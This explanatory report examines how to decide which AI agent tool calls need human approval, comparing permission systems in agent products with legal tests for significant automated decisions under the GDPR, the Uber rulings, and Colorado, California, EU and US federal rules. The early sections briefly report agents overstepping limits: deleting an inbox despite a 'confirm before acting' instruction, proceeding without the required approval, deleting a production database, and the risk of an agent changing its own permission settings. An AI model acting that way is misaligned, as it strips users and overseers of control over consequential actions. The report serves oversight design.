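# Deciding which AI agent actions need authorization

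## What an agent action is and what it means to authorize one

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. A chatbot that receives a complaint about a late refund can only write a reply, while an agent with access to the shop's payment system can issue the refund. Companies now connect agents to email accounts, customer records and cloud servers, and someone has to decide which actions the agent may take alone and which should wait for a person's permission. That permission is authorization, whether the person gives it beforehand in general terms or when the agent is about to act.

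Engineers and legislators have each developed tests that could draw this line. Engineers mostly ask whether anyone can undo an action and how much damage it could do. Legislators have singled out certain automated decisions, such as those about housing, credit or work, because of their effect on the person concerned. Each statute has its own term for these decisions, but this report calls them all "significant decisions". The engineering tests mainly protect whoever is using the agent, while the legal tests protect the people the agent makes decisions about.

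### From an instruction to a tool call

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. Suppose a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude plans to transcribe each photo, extract the vendor and amount, categorize the expense and file it through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may pause to ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again. The user's one-sentence request specified almost none of these steps.

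Each time an agent uses something outside the model, it makes a tool call, which is one request to one tool. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, an open standard for connecting models to tools, a server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The model picks a tool and writes a structured request with the inputs filled in, but it cannot execute the request itself. The software around the model, called the harness, passes the request to the server, which carries it out. The result then goes back to the model, which uses it to decide its next step.

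Software can intervene between the request and its execution. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that each call should be authorized at this point, not allowed automatically because the agent received a broad credential at the start. An agent with the password to a property manager's email account can prove whose account it is using (authentication), but the password doesn't establish that the manager wanted a particular message sent to a particular tenant. Surapani and colleagues count both reading a file and transferring money as tool calls, and they cite a tally of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, which is too many to sort by hand.

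An approval prompt shows a person the action an agent proposes, and the agent waits for a yes or no before taking it. Under the MCP specification, a human should always be able to deny a tool call, and applications should ask for confirmation of "sensitive operations". Developers have to work out for themselves which operations are sensitive.

An agent can also pause of its own accord. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish checkpoints, which are pauses at fixed steps, from escalations, which the agent initiates. Escalation helps where nobody can predict the difficult cases, but it depends on the model recognising one, whereas a checkpoint in the harness does not. In its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic explains that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules, so instructions in a prompt influence what the model attempts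 but not what the program allows. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recalls a case in which an agent began deleting a safety researcher's inbox despite the researcher's instruction to "confirm before acting".

### Four responses to a proposed action

Software that intercepts a tool call can allow it, allow it and log it, ask for approval first, or block it. Most products use a mix of these. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without approval. They need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory or to submit any workflow. The developers added the home-directory rule because an agent that could write there without approval might change its own permission settings.

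Logging an agent's actions is less disruptive than asking for approval. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, recommends a ledger of the agent's actions, which lets users see far more of what the agent does without slowing it down. The paper adds that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. For example, a record of a payment to the wrong account is little help if the money can't be recovered.

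Shavit and colleagues would forbid some actions outright, such as controlling weapons, rather than leave them open to approval. Forbidding an action takes a capability away from the user, but it requires none of their attention and still works when they are tired. Lecture slides from UT Austin therefore treat what an agent can access and when it must ask permission as separate settings. The operating system enforces the limits on files and networks, even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

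Products that use the same permission labels can behave differently. Claude Code checks its "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", so a rule to ask prevails over a rule to allow. Docker's *Permissions* documentation gives the order as deny, allow, ask, so a call that matches both an "allow" rule and an "ask" rule runs without a prompt. Some products also let a second AI model decide. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes went ahead without asking, for instance when it created an email draft. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no way to set permissions for that browser.

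Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best available figures on how often agent actions are subject to safeguards or human involvement. It sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public interface for developers. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. A Claude model classified the calls with a limited view of each customer's system, and the human involvement it counted includes much more than approval prompts.

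### Standing permission and approval of a single action

When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, the user can answer "Yes" or "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that form. The first answer approves a single command, which the user can see. The second grants standing permission by saving a rule for all future sessions in that code repository, so it can cover any number of commands the user will never see. For file edits, the broader permission expires when the session ends.

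People who can grant standing permission often decline to. Yan asked 35 participants without software backgrounds to set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", which requires the agent to check with the user each time. The sample was small and the task was simulated, but the result suggests that people given a system of standing rules may in practice still approve actions one at a time. Anthropic's Plan Mode is a compromise in which the user reviews, edits and approves the agent's whole plan before the agent acts.

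Neither form handles sequences of actions well. An agent may have permission to read a customer list and permission to send email, and together these let it leak the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the reviewer the user's original intent and the combined consequence alongside the exact action. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more everyday case, in which a user asks an agent to book a restaurant. The agent gives the user's address to one provider, the booking fails, and the agent moves on to another. The first provider now has the address, although it supplied nothing and the user authorized a dinner reservation.

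### The person who approves and the person affected

So far, the person answering the prompt has been the one with something to lose. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. An affected person is anyone who bears the consequences of the action, often someone other than the principal.

Suppose a software company asks an agent to clear out unused cloud storage, and the agent deletes the production database, which holds the live data the company's product runs on. The company takes a heavy and immediate loss, and its customers may suffer too. An approval prompt suits this case well because the company would have made the decision, and it had the strongest reason to say no.

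Suppose a landlord's agent screens rental applications and decides to reject an applicant because it has matched her name to a stranger's eviction record. The landlord is the principal, so if the software requires approval before sending the rejection, the landlord is the one who gives it. The landlord may have a dozen other applicants and lose almost nothing by turning away a good one. The approval prompt can work as intended, with the landlord understanding the question and thinking before agreeing, and still not help the applicant. She never sees the prompt and may not know that an agent was involved. Her protection depends on whether the landlord is conscientious enough to check the eviction record and notices the mistake.

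Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, make the more general point that whoever authorizes an action may not be the one who later needs it put right. They audited 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Thirty clearly described effects on third parties, and six clearly placed a checkpoint before a consequential action. Only one clearly described how someone could challenge an action and obtain a review, and it dealt with contestable AI in general, not with a running agent. These counts are weak evidence of how common the safeguards are, because a single coder did most of the work on a hand-picked sample and companies may have controls that they don't write about. But the counts do suggest that people who publish agent designs have thought much more about the user's control than about the applicant's.

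### What the laws attach to a decision

Laws on automated decisions focus on the person affected, and they generally do not require anyone to approve an action before it happens. The closest to such a requirement is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes as an in-principle prohibition of fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists the exceptions as the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, or authorization by law. An organisation that relies on consent or contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

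Other jurisdictions put even more emphasis on what happens after a decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the United Kingdom now permits most solely automated decisions by default, so long as the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk systems, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Colorado's governor signed a new statute in May 2026. Dupree, in *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, summarises its duties as disclosure before use, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, and an opportunity for human review where commercially reasonable. According to the Colorado General Assembly's own summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, consumers must request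 that review and can do so only after a decision has gone against them.

A developer who uses a statute's definition to decide where to put approval prompts is therefore using it for a purpose it was not written for. I see two problems with this.

Legislators can use a broad definition because a notice is easy to repeat and human review takes up someone's time only when a person asks for it. An authorization prompt takes up someone's time at every matching action. The legal definitions also cover only decisions about people, so they leave out actions such as deleting a production database. Even where a definition does apply, a prompt doesn't replace the protections the law provides. A landlord who answers "yes" to a prompt about an applicant hasn't given the applicant notice, reasons or a way to appeal.

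### Misses and false alarms

Any test a developer adopts will sometimes misclassify an action, either by letting it proceed when it should have waited for approval (a miss) or by making it wait unnecessarily (a false alarm).

| | The software asks first | The software lets the action run |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval needed** | Correct hold: the agent asks before deleting the production database | Miss: the agent deletes it without asking |
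| **Approval not needed** | False alarm: the agent asks before reading a log file | Correct pass: the agent reads the log file |

Reducing the number of harmful actions that a rule misses tends to increase the number of harmless ones it stops. Yan built a classifier that reads a tool's name, description and input schema and assigns it to categories such as deleting or spending, then simulated a rule blocking each category. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked category and stopped 4% of those outside it. When Yan had it refer low-confidence cases to a person, the share of tools in the blocked category that could get through fell to 11%, and the share of other tools interrupted needlessly rose to 7%. The test set was deliberately weighted toward ambiguous tools, so the error rates for ordinary ones may well be lower.

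The number of errors a rule produces also depends on how rare dangerous actions are. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible. Suppose, for illustration, that only those calls needed approval. Software that asked about every call would then raise 124 false alarms for each useful prompt, and software that never asked would miss about 8,000 calls in the sample that needed approval.

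Correctly holding an action for approval only gives someone the chance to reject it. In Yan's study, participants who had to approve every action still approved 40% of those that went beyond the assigned task.

The table also depends on everyone agreeing about which actions needed approval. The landlord who is happy with automatic rejections will count an approval prompt before each one as a false alarm, while the applicant with the wrong eviction record will count a rejection sent without a prompt as a miss.

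## Legal or similarly significant effects: the European test

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies only when all three conditions are met: an organisation has made a decision about someone, the decision is "based solely on automated processing", and it produces legal effects concerning that person or "similarly significantly affects" them.

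The first two conditions concern how the organisation decides. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in its own right where lenders relied on it heavily. The second condition is not met if a person genuinely reconsiders the outcome. Only the third concerns a decision's effect on someone, so it is the one a developer could borrow to choose which agent actions should wait for approval.

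The GDPR does not define "legal" or "similarly significant" effects. Recital 71, part of its preamble, gives examples. Europe's data protection authorities have also issued guidelines, known as WP251, which they last revised in February 2018. Judges use both texts but are not bound by either.

### Legal effects

Under the guidelines, a decision has a legal effect if it affects someone's legal status, their rights under a contract, or other legal rights, such as the right to vote or to take legal action. The authorities' examples are cancelling a contract, granting or refusing child or housing benefit, and refusing someone citizenship or entry to a country. CIPL (2017), a think tank on data policy, commented on a draft and thought legal effects were easier to identify than similarly significant ones, but it questioned one of the draft's examples, automatic disconnection from a service. The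 final version lists the cancellation of a contract instead.

Taken literally, "legal effect" includes any change to a person's rights under a contract. A publisher's agent that cancels a reader's €5 subscription changes such rights, just as a bank's agent does when it closes her account. The guidelines also state that Article 22 covers only serious effects, which would presumably exclude the subscription, but they don't explain how to reconcile that limit with the literal reading. A developer who followed the literal reading would put an approval prompt before every cancellation of a customer's contract, however small.

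### Similarly significant effects

Recital 71 gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. In both cases someone can lose a great deal without losing a legal right, because nobody has a right to a particular loan or job.

The authorities attach some importance to the word "similarly". The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced covered decisions that "significantly" affected a person. From the added word, the authorities infer that the effect must now be comparable to a legal one. A decision reaches that level if it has the potential to do any of the following:

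- significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on them
- exclude them or discriminate against them, which the authorities call the most extreme case

The authorities concede that it is "difficult to be precise" about the threshold. They suggest that decisions about someone's finances (such as eligibility for credit), access to health services, employment and education could meet it.

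In the earlier example, a landlord's agent rejects an applicant because of a stranger's eviction record. Private renting is in neither set of examples, so a lawyer would have to argue from the factors. The agent would send the same rejection email whatever the applicant's other options, but the effect on her depends on them. If she can rent a similar flat nearby, she may lose an afternoon. If every landlord in town screens applicants against the same faulty record, the rejection is one of a series that shuts her out of housing.

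Under the guidelines, whether an advert has a significant effect can depend heavily on who sees it. Showing an advert for a mainstream fashion shop to women in Brussels aged 25 to 35 will not usually have a significant effect. Regularly showing adverts for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty might, because that person may take the loans and go further into debt. The authorities would consider how intrusively the advertiser had tracked people, what those people expected and wanted, how the advert reached them, and whether the advertiser had used knowledge of their vulnerabilities. Personalised prices can also have a significant effect, for example if they are high enough to effectively bar someone from buying.

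A decision that affects a person may have little to do with that person's own conduct. In another of the guidelines' examples, a card company lowers a customer's credit limit based on an analysis of other customers who live in the same area and shop at the same stores, rather than on her own repayment history.

This test is awkward for software that sorts tool calls. Yan's classifier could detect that a tool sends email but not that the recipient is in debt. An agent could check the recipient's finances before deciding whether to ask for approval, but it would then be processing more sensitive information about her to find out whether she needed protection.

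Even an entry in a file can have a significant effect. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to link data from different public bodies and flag people as worth investigating for possible fraud. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) recounts that the court found a risk report had no legal effect but did significantly affect the private life of the person it concerned. The court decided the case under the European Convention on Human Rights and left open whether a report met the full definition in Article 22 of the GDPR, so the ruling is only indirect authority on the GDPR. But many developers would class marking a customer's record "possible fraud" as a routine edit, even though an agent that does this is doing something similar to SyRI.

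### The Uber and Ola judgments

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in Amsterdam to find out how the companies' algorithms allocated rides, set fares and scored drivers for fraud. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the Court of Appeal limited this right to decisions that meet Article 22's conditions, including the effect condition. If an algorithm had not significantly affected a driver, the company did not have to explain the algorithm's logic to that driver under this provision.

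The Amsterdam District Court ruled first, in March 2021, in two cases against Uber and one against Ola. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), the Ola judgment was the first in which a Dutch court recognised a right to an explanation of the logic behind a fully automated decision. In the Uber cases, however, the court accepted that automated ride allocation and pricing had some influence on drivers' work but found no legal or significant effect. It also found that an automatic, temporary block on a driver's account did not meet the threshold, because nobody had shown that the block had a lasting effect.

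In April 2023 the Court of Appeal granted most of the drivers' requests. Biber reports that the court found several practices to be automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores, and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud.

Deactivation was the clearest case. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary records that the drivers could no longer work through Uber and lost significant income. Uber said its staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

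Pricing was harder, because no single fare makes much difference to a driver. The judges therefore considered the system as a whole. They noted that Uber applied it to every passenger, so that drivers faced "successive decisions, each with financial consequences that determine the income they can earn" (quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*). For example, if a new formula paid a driver 50 cents less per ride, a driver who completed 20 rides a day, 250 days a year, would lose €2,500 a year.

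Similar reasoning applies to how rides are allocated, since a driver earns nothing from a ride that goes to someone else. It also helps explain why a score can matter before a driver loses an account. Ola used earnings profiles and fraud probability scores when allocating work, according to TaxiPoint, and the court ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about how it used them.

The pricing ruling is the most useful of these for designing approval rules, because it involves a problem that software examining one tool call at a time would miss. Each fare is small and routine, so a person who had to approve thousands of them would learn nothing about their combined effect on drivers. Approval would do more good when the company adopts or changes the pricing formula, because those decisions are rare and determine all the fares that follow.

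Uber said that the rulings concerned only a few UK drivers in very specific circumstances. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to follow the April decision, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply.

### The 2026 fine for automatic suspensions

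In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations and for failing to inform drivers about them adequately. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case grew out of complaints by 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares. Drivers with low customer ratings also faced suspension and, if the ratings stayed low, permanent removal.

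*Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case, explains that these decisions counted as significant because a driver with a blocked account can no longer take rides or earn money from them. That is true from the first day of a block, and the Dutch authority included temporary deactivations in its finding.

Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. Uber counted 126 deactivations for low ratings in Europe in 2021.

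The regulator's view of short suspensions seems better, at least for drivers with no other income. A driver who depends on each week's fares may be unable to pay the rent after a short suspension, and the guidelines list prolonged effects as only one of several alternatives. The argument that a short suspension is not significant still has some support, because the District Court found in 2021 that a temporary block was not significant and the guidelines do mention duration.

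A small number of affected drivers may justify a smaller fine, but it doesn't change whether Article 22 applies. The article protects individuals, so a decision that takes away one person's livelihood is enough. Engineers who assess an action by how many people or systems it could affect would give the same decision a low score. They might also call a suspension reversible because an administrator can restore the account in seconds, but the driver doesn't get back the lost fares.

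Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board noted in October 2026 that there was no final judicial decision.

Courts have said little about how small a loss can be and still count as significant. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled on what explanation the customer could demand, but did not set a threshold for when a refusal is significant.

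### The British definition and the EU's proposed amendment

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the change, keeps the substance of the effect condition and uses the term "significant decision" for a decision that produces a legal effect for the person or has a similarly significant effect.

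In 2023, James Farrar, director of Worker Info Exchange, which brought the Amsterdam cases, warned that the British government planned to take away the protections the drivers had just won. The Act did loosen the rules for decisions that meet the test. It allows most of them with safeguards, and is stricter about those that use sensitive data such as health records. But the wording of the test is close enough to the original that a British lawyer could still argue from the Amsterdam judgments, although they don't bind British courts.

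The Act also introduces Article 22D, which allows the Secretary of State to settle doubtful cases by specifying in regulations whether a type of decision has a similarly significant effect. A minister could declare that suspending a driver's account always does, which would give companies certainty, or that it never does, which would remove the safeguards from drivers who need them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a different change as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under WP251, organisations can't rely on Article 22's exception for contracts if they could reach the same goal in another effective and less intrusive way. The Commission would let organisations use the exception even where a person could have made the decision. It would also redraft the article, replacing the right not to be subject to these automated decisions with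 a list of conditions under which organisations may make them.

The amendment would keep the reference to legal or similarly significant effects. It would make more automated decisions lawful, but it would not make it easier to predict which ones are significant. The amendment needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, and Eduverse lists the original Article 22 as still in force in the EU.

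### What an open standard gains and loses

Article 22 is an open standard, meaning that legislators described the kind of effect that matters and left others to recognise it in particular cases. The best argument for this approach is that it covered Uber's systems. The legislators who adopted the GDPR in 2016 had online credit and recruitment in mind, and Recital 71 mentions neither ride allocation nor fraud probability scores. The judges could still assess both by their effect on drivers' incomes. Uber also could not avoid Article 22 by saying it had deactivated an account rather than dismissed a worker.

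This flexibility is even more valuable for agents, because developers can connect them to new tools much faster than a legislature can amend a list. It also lets a court consider a person's circumstances, as in the loan advert example, where a fixed list would treat every recipient alike.

The best argument against an open standard comes from the same litigation. Two courts in the same city considered Uber's allocation and pricing, with lawyers on both sides and plenty of time, and disagreed about whether the effects were significant. On temporary suspensions, a court found no significant effect in 2021 and a regulator found one in 2026. Some of the events behind the fine date from 2018, and the appeal is still to come. Software that intercepts a tool call may have a fraction of a second to decide whether to ask for approval, and no programmer can write a reliable check for a question on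 which judges and regulators have disagreed for years.

The uncertainty also hurts companies that try to comply. Uber faces a very large fine partly for a practice that a court had earlier ruled fell below the threshold. A cautious company might respond by holding every action that affects a customer for authorization, which would produce many false alarms, while a less cautious one might wait to see whether anyone sues.

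This objection is much stronger for borderline cases than for clear ones. Refusing someone a mortgage, for example, is plainly significant even without a court ruling. The guidelines also refer to a decision's potential effects, which people can assess in advance. The authorities recommend that organisations unsure whether Article 22 applies carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data they use.

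A company can judge which effects are "similarly significant" when it designs a system. Its staff know that the agent will suspend drivers or screen tenants, they can find out how a suspension or rejection affects people, and they can decide once that all such actions need a person's approval. It makes much less sense to have the agent interpret "similarly significant" at every tool call. The agent needs a condition it can check, such as whether the action rejects a rental application.

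## Lists of covered decisions and graded impact levels

Legislators can list the kinds of decisions a law covers, such as those about housing or insurance, which gives software a condition it can check. Colorado, California and the EU each have such a list, and the US federal government has one for its own agencies. Canada's federal government instead grades its systems on four levels, based partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them.

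### Colorado's seven domains

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the term "consequential decision" for a significant decision. The decision must concern one of seven domains:

- education enrollment or opportunities
- employment that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship
- the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado
- financial or lending services
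- insurance
- health-care services
- essential government services and public benefits

Within these domains, the act covers any "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer that relates to providing the service or opportunity, or to the consumer's access, eligibility, selection or compensation. Employees and job applicants count as consumers. The landlord's rejection of the rental applicant is covered because it concerns the lease of a home, even if she could have found another flat.

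The act also covers prices and other terms that differ between consumers, but only where the difference is reasonably likely to materially limit, delay, effectively deny or otherwise fundamentally alter someone's access. A landlord who charges one tenant $5 a month more than another would probably not be covered. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft that the attorney general's office filed in August, gives the more serious example of a landlord who demands a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because a system scored the tenant's risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The draft treats this as an adverse outcome that the landlord must explain, which makes sense because an extra month's rent can easily stop someone from moving in.

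The act is narrower than its list suggests. Most of it does not apply to hospitals, doctors and health plans covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers that Colorado already regulates under a separate statute on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. These exemptions avoid duplicate regulation. A developer choosing where to put approval prompts has no reason to copy them, because an agent that wrongly refuses a patient an appointment does the same harm whichever law applies to the hospital.

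### What Colorado excludes

The act excludes "low-stakes or routine" decisions, including routine scheduling, customer service triage, administrative routing and workflow management. The exclusion applies only if the activity does not materially influence someone's eligibility, selection, compensation, price or access in a covered domain. An insurer's agent that sorts incoming calls by topic would normally be excluded, but not if it sends some claims to a queue that nobody reads until the payment deadline has passed. The insurer therefore can't rely on the label "triage" and has to find out what happens to the claims.

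Other exclusions, which have no such condition, cover advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search, content moderation, and activities relating to technologies for cybersecurity, fraud prevention and control of money laundering. The adverts for high-interest loans from the European guidelines therefore fall outside Colorado's definition, regardless of how much harm they do.

A developer who copied the act's exclusion for fraud prevention into an approval rule would lose a useful check for no benefit. The exclusion makes some sense for explanations, because a bank that explains its fraud checks to a customer may help the next fraudster evade them, although another provision of the act already lets companies withhold explanations that would compromise fraud prevention. But having an employee approve an account freeze would reveal nothing to the customer.

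### From the 2024 act to the 2026 act

Colorado's first attempt, Senate Bill 24-205, combined a list with an open standard. It named eight domains, including legal services, which the new act omits. A decision also had to have a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether someone received the service or on its cost or terms. The new act drops that phrase for decisions about access, so it relies mainly on the domains and exclusions to separate important decisions from trivial ones.

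The 2024 act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, and legislators later postponed its start to 30 June 2026. In April 2026, the AI developer xAI sued to stop the attorney general from enforcing it, as Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* recounts. xAI argued, among other things, that the act's duty to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" violated the constitutional right to free speech. The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first litigation to limit states' power to regulate AI.

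Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law omits the mandatory risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, and focuses on informing people about adverse outcomes.

The lawsuit continues. According to an article in the National Law Review, the new act makes many of xAI's claims moot because it removes the duties about discrimination. But an order of 27 April, listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* docket, also bars the attorney general from enforcing any replacement enacted in the same legislative session. The bar covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request, and the docket showed none as of mid-November. The act can therefore come into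 force on 1 January while the attorney general still cannot enforce it.

The attorney general must adopt the rules by 1 January too. His office revised its August draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. The office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw pointed out that the promise wasn't binding and asked for at least twelve months' grace. Crenshaw also complained that the office had published no estimate of compliance costs. Consumer groups, including EPIC, pressed for stronger rules.

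### What California cut from its list

California's rules on automated decisions also start to bind companies on 1 January 2027. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote them under the state's consumer privacy law, and they use the term "significant decision" for the decisions they cover. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, identifies five domains that both California and Colorado cover: financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and health care. California's list leaves out insurance and public benefits. It also covers only the "provision or denial" of a service, while Colorado has a separate test for prices and terms.

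Fewer organisations have to comply in California than in Colorado, which has no size threshold and includes nonprofits. A California business must have annual revenue of about $28 million or more, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. The technology must also "substantially replace" human decision-making.

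The agency's draft of November 2024 also named insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services such as groceries, medicine and fuel, and it covered access to a service as well as its provision or denial. The agency removed all of these in May 2025. It also dropped requirements on behavioural advertising, automated profiling of workers and students, and training AI systems in that revision, and it narrowed its definition of the technology.

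Businesses, state legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom had criticised the earlier draft as too broad or too expensive. The agency justified its changes largely as simplifying implementation. It estimated that they would cut the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules from $834 million to $143 million, and that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

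The agency changed so much at once that we can't tell from these figures how much the shorter list saved. They also measure the cost of notices, opt-outs and appeals, which is a poor guide to the cost of approval prompts. But they help explain why some important things are missing from the final list. Suppose a shop's agent closes a housebound customer's grocery delivery and store credit accounts. She needs the groceries and may manage without the credit, but only the credit account clearly falls within one of California's five domains.

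### Annex III of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its list to systems rather than to individual decisions. A system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Providers must manage the risks of their high-risk systems, document how the systems work, and design them so that people can oversee them.

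Many entries are narrower than these headings suggest. Under essential services, Annex III covers public benefits, credit scoring, emergency calls, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not private renting. An agent that screens tenants might still be high-risk if it assesses their creditworthiness, but no entry clearly covers one that rejects an applicant over an eviction record.

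| | Colorado | California | EU Annex III |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Independent contractors** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Private renting** | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| **Credit** | Yes | Yes | Creditworthiness and credit scores |
| **Insurance** | Yes, but most insurers comply through another law | Removed in 2025 | Life and health insurance |
| **Public benefits** | Yes | Not named | Yes |
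| **Critical infrastructure** | No | No | Safety components |

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, for example by polishing the language of a finished letter.
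- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's work performance, finances or behaviour. A recruiter's agent that converts CVs to a common format could therefore qualify for the exemption, but not if it also estimates how reliable each candidate is. The provider itself judges whether the exemption applies and must document that judgment before putting the system on the market.

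The obligations for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety laws regulate.

Classifying whole systems by their intended use works well for a product that does one job, but a general-purpose agent might both book meetings and rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that puts such an agent to a listed use can take on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider. The company must still decide which of the agent's actions need approval. If it required approval for every action because the system was high-risk, its recruiters would have to approve the meetings as well as the rankings.

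### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how US federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum requires special precautions for "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
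- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

Unlike the state lists, this definition could cover an agent that deletes a production database, if the database supported critical infrastructure or held classified information. OMB is writing rules for the government's own agencies and wants to protect the government's property as well as the public. A company that deploys an agent also has an interest in protecting both its own property and the public.

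OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as controlling the safety-critical functions of dams or electrical grids. An agency can override the presumption if it determines in writing that a particular use does not meet the definition. This is a sensible compromise between a list and an open standard, because it gives officials a default for listed uses but lets them exempt a harmless one if they give reasons.

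Agencies using high-impact AI must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people affected by its decisions a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, after which they had to stop using any system that didn't comply unless they had a waiver.

### Canada's four impact levels

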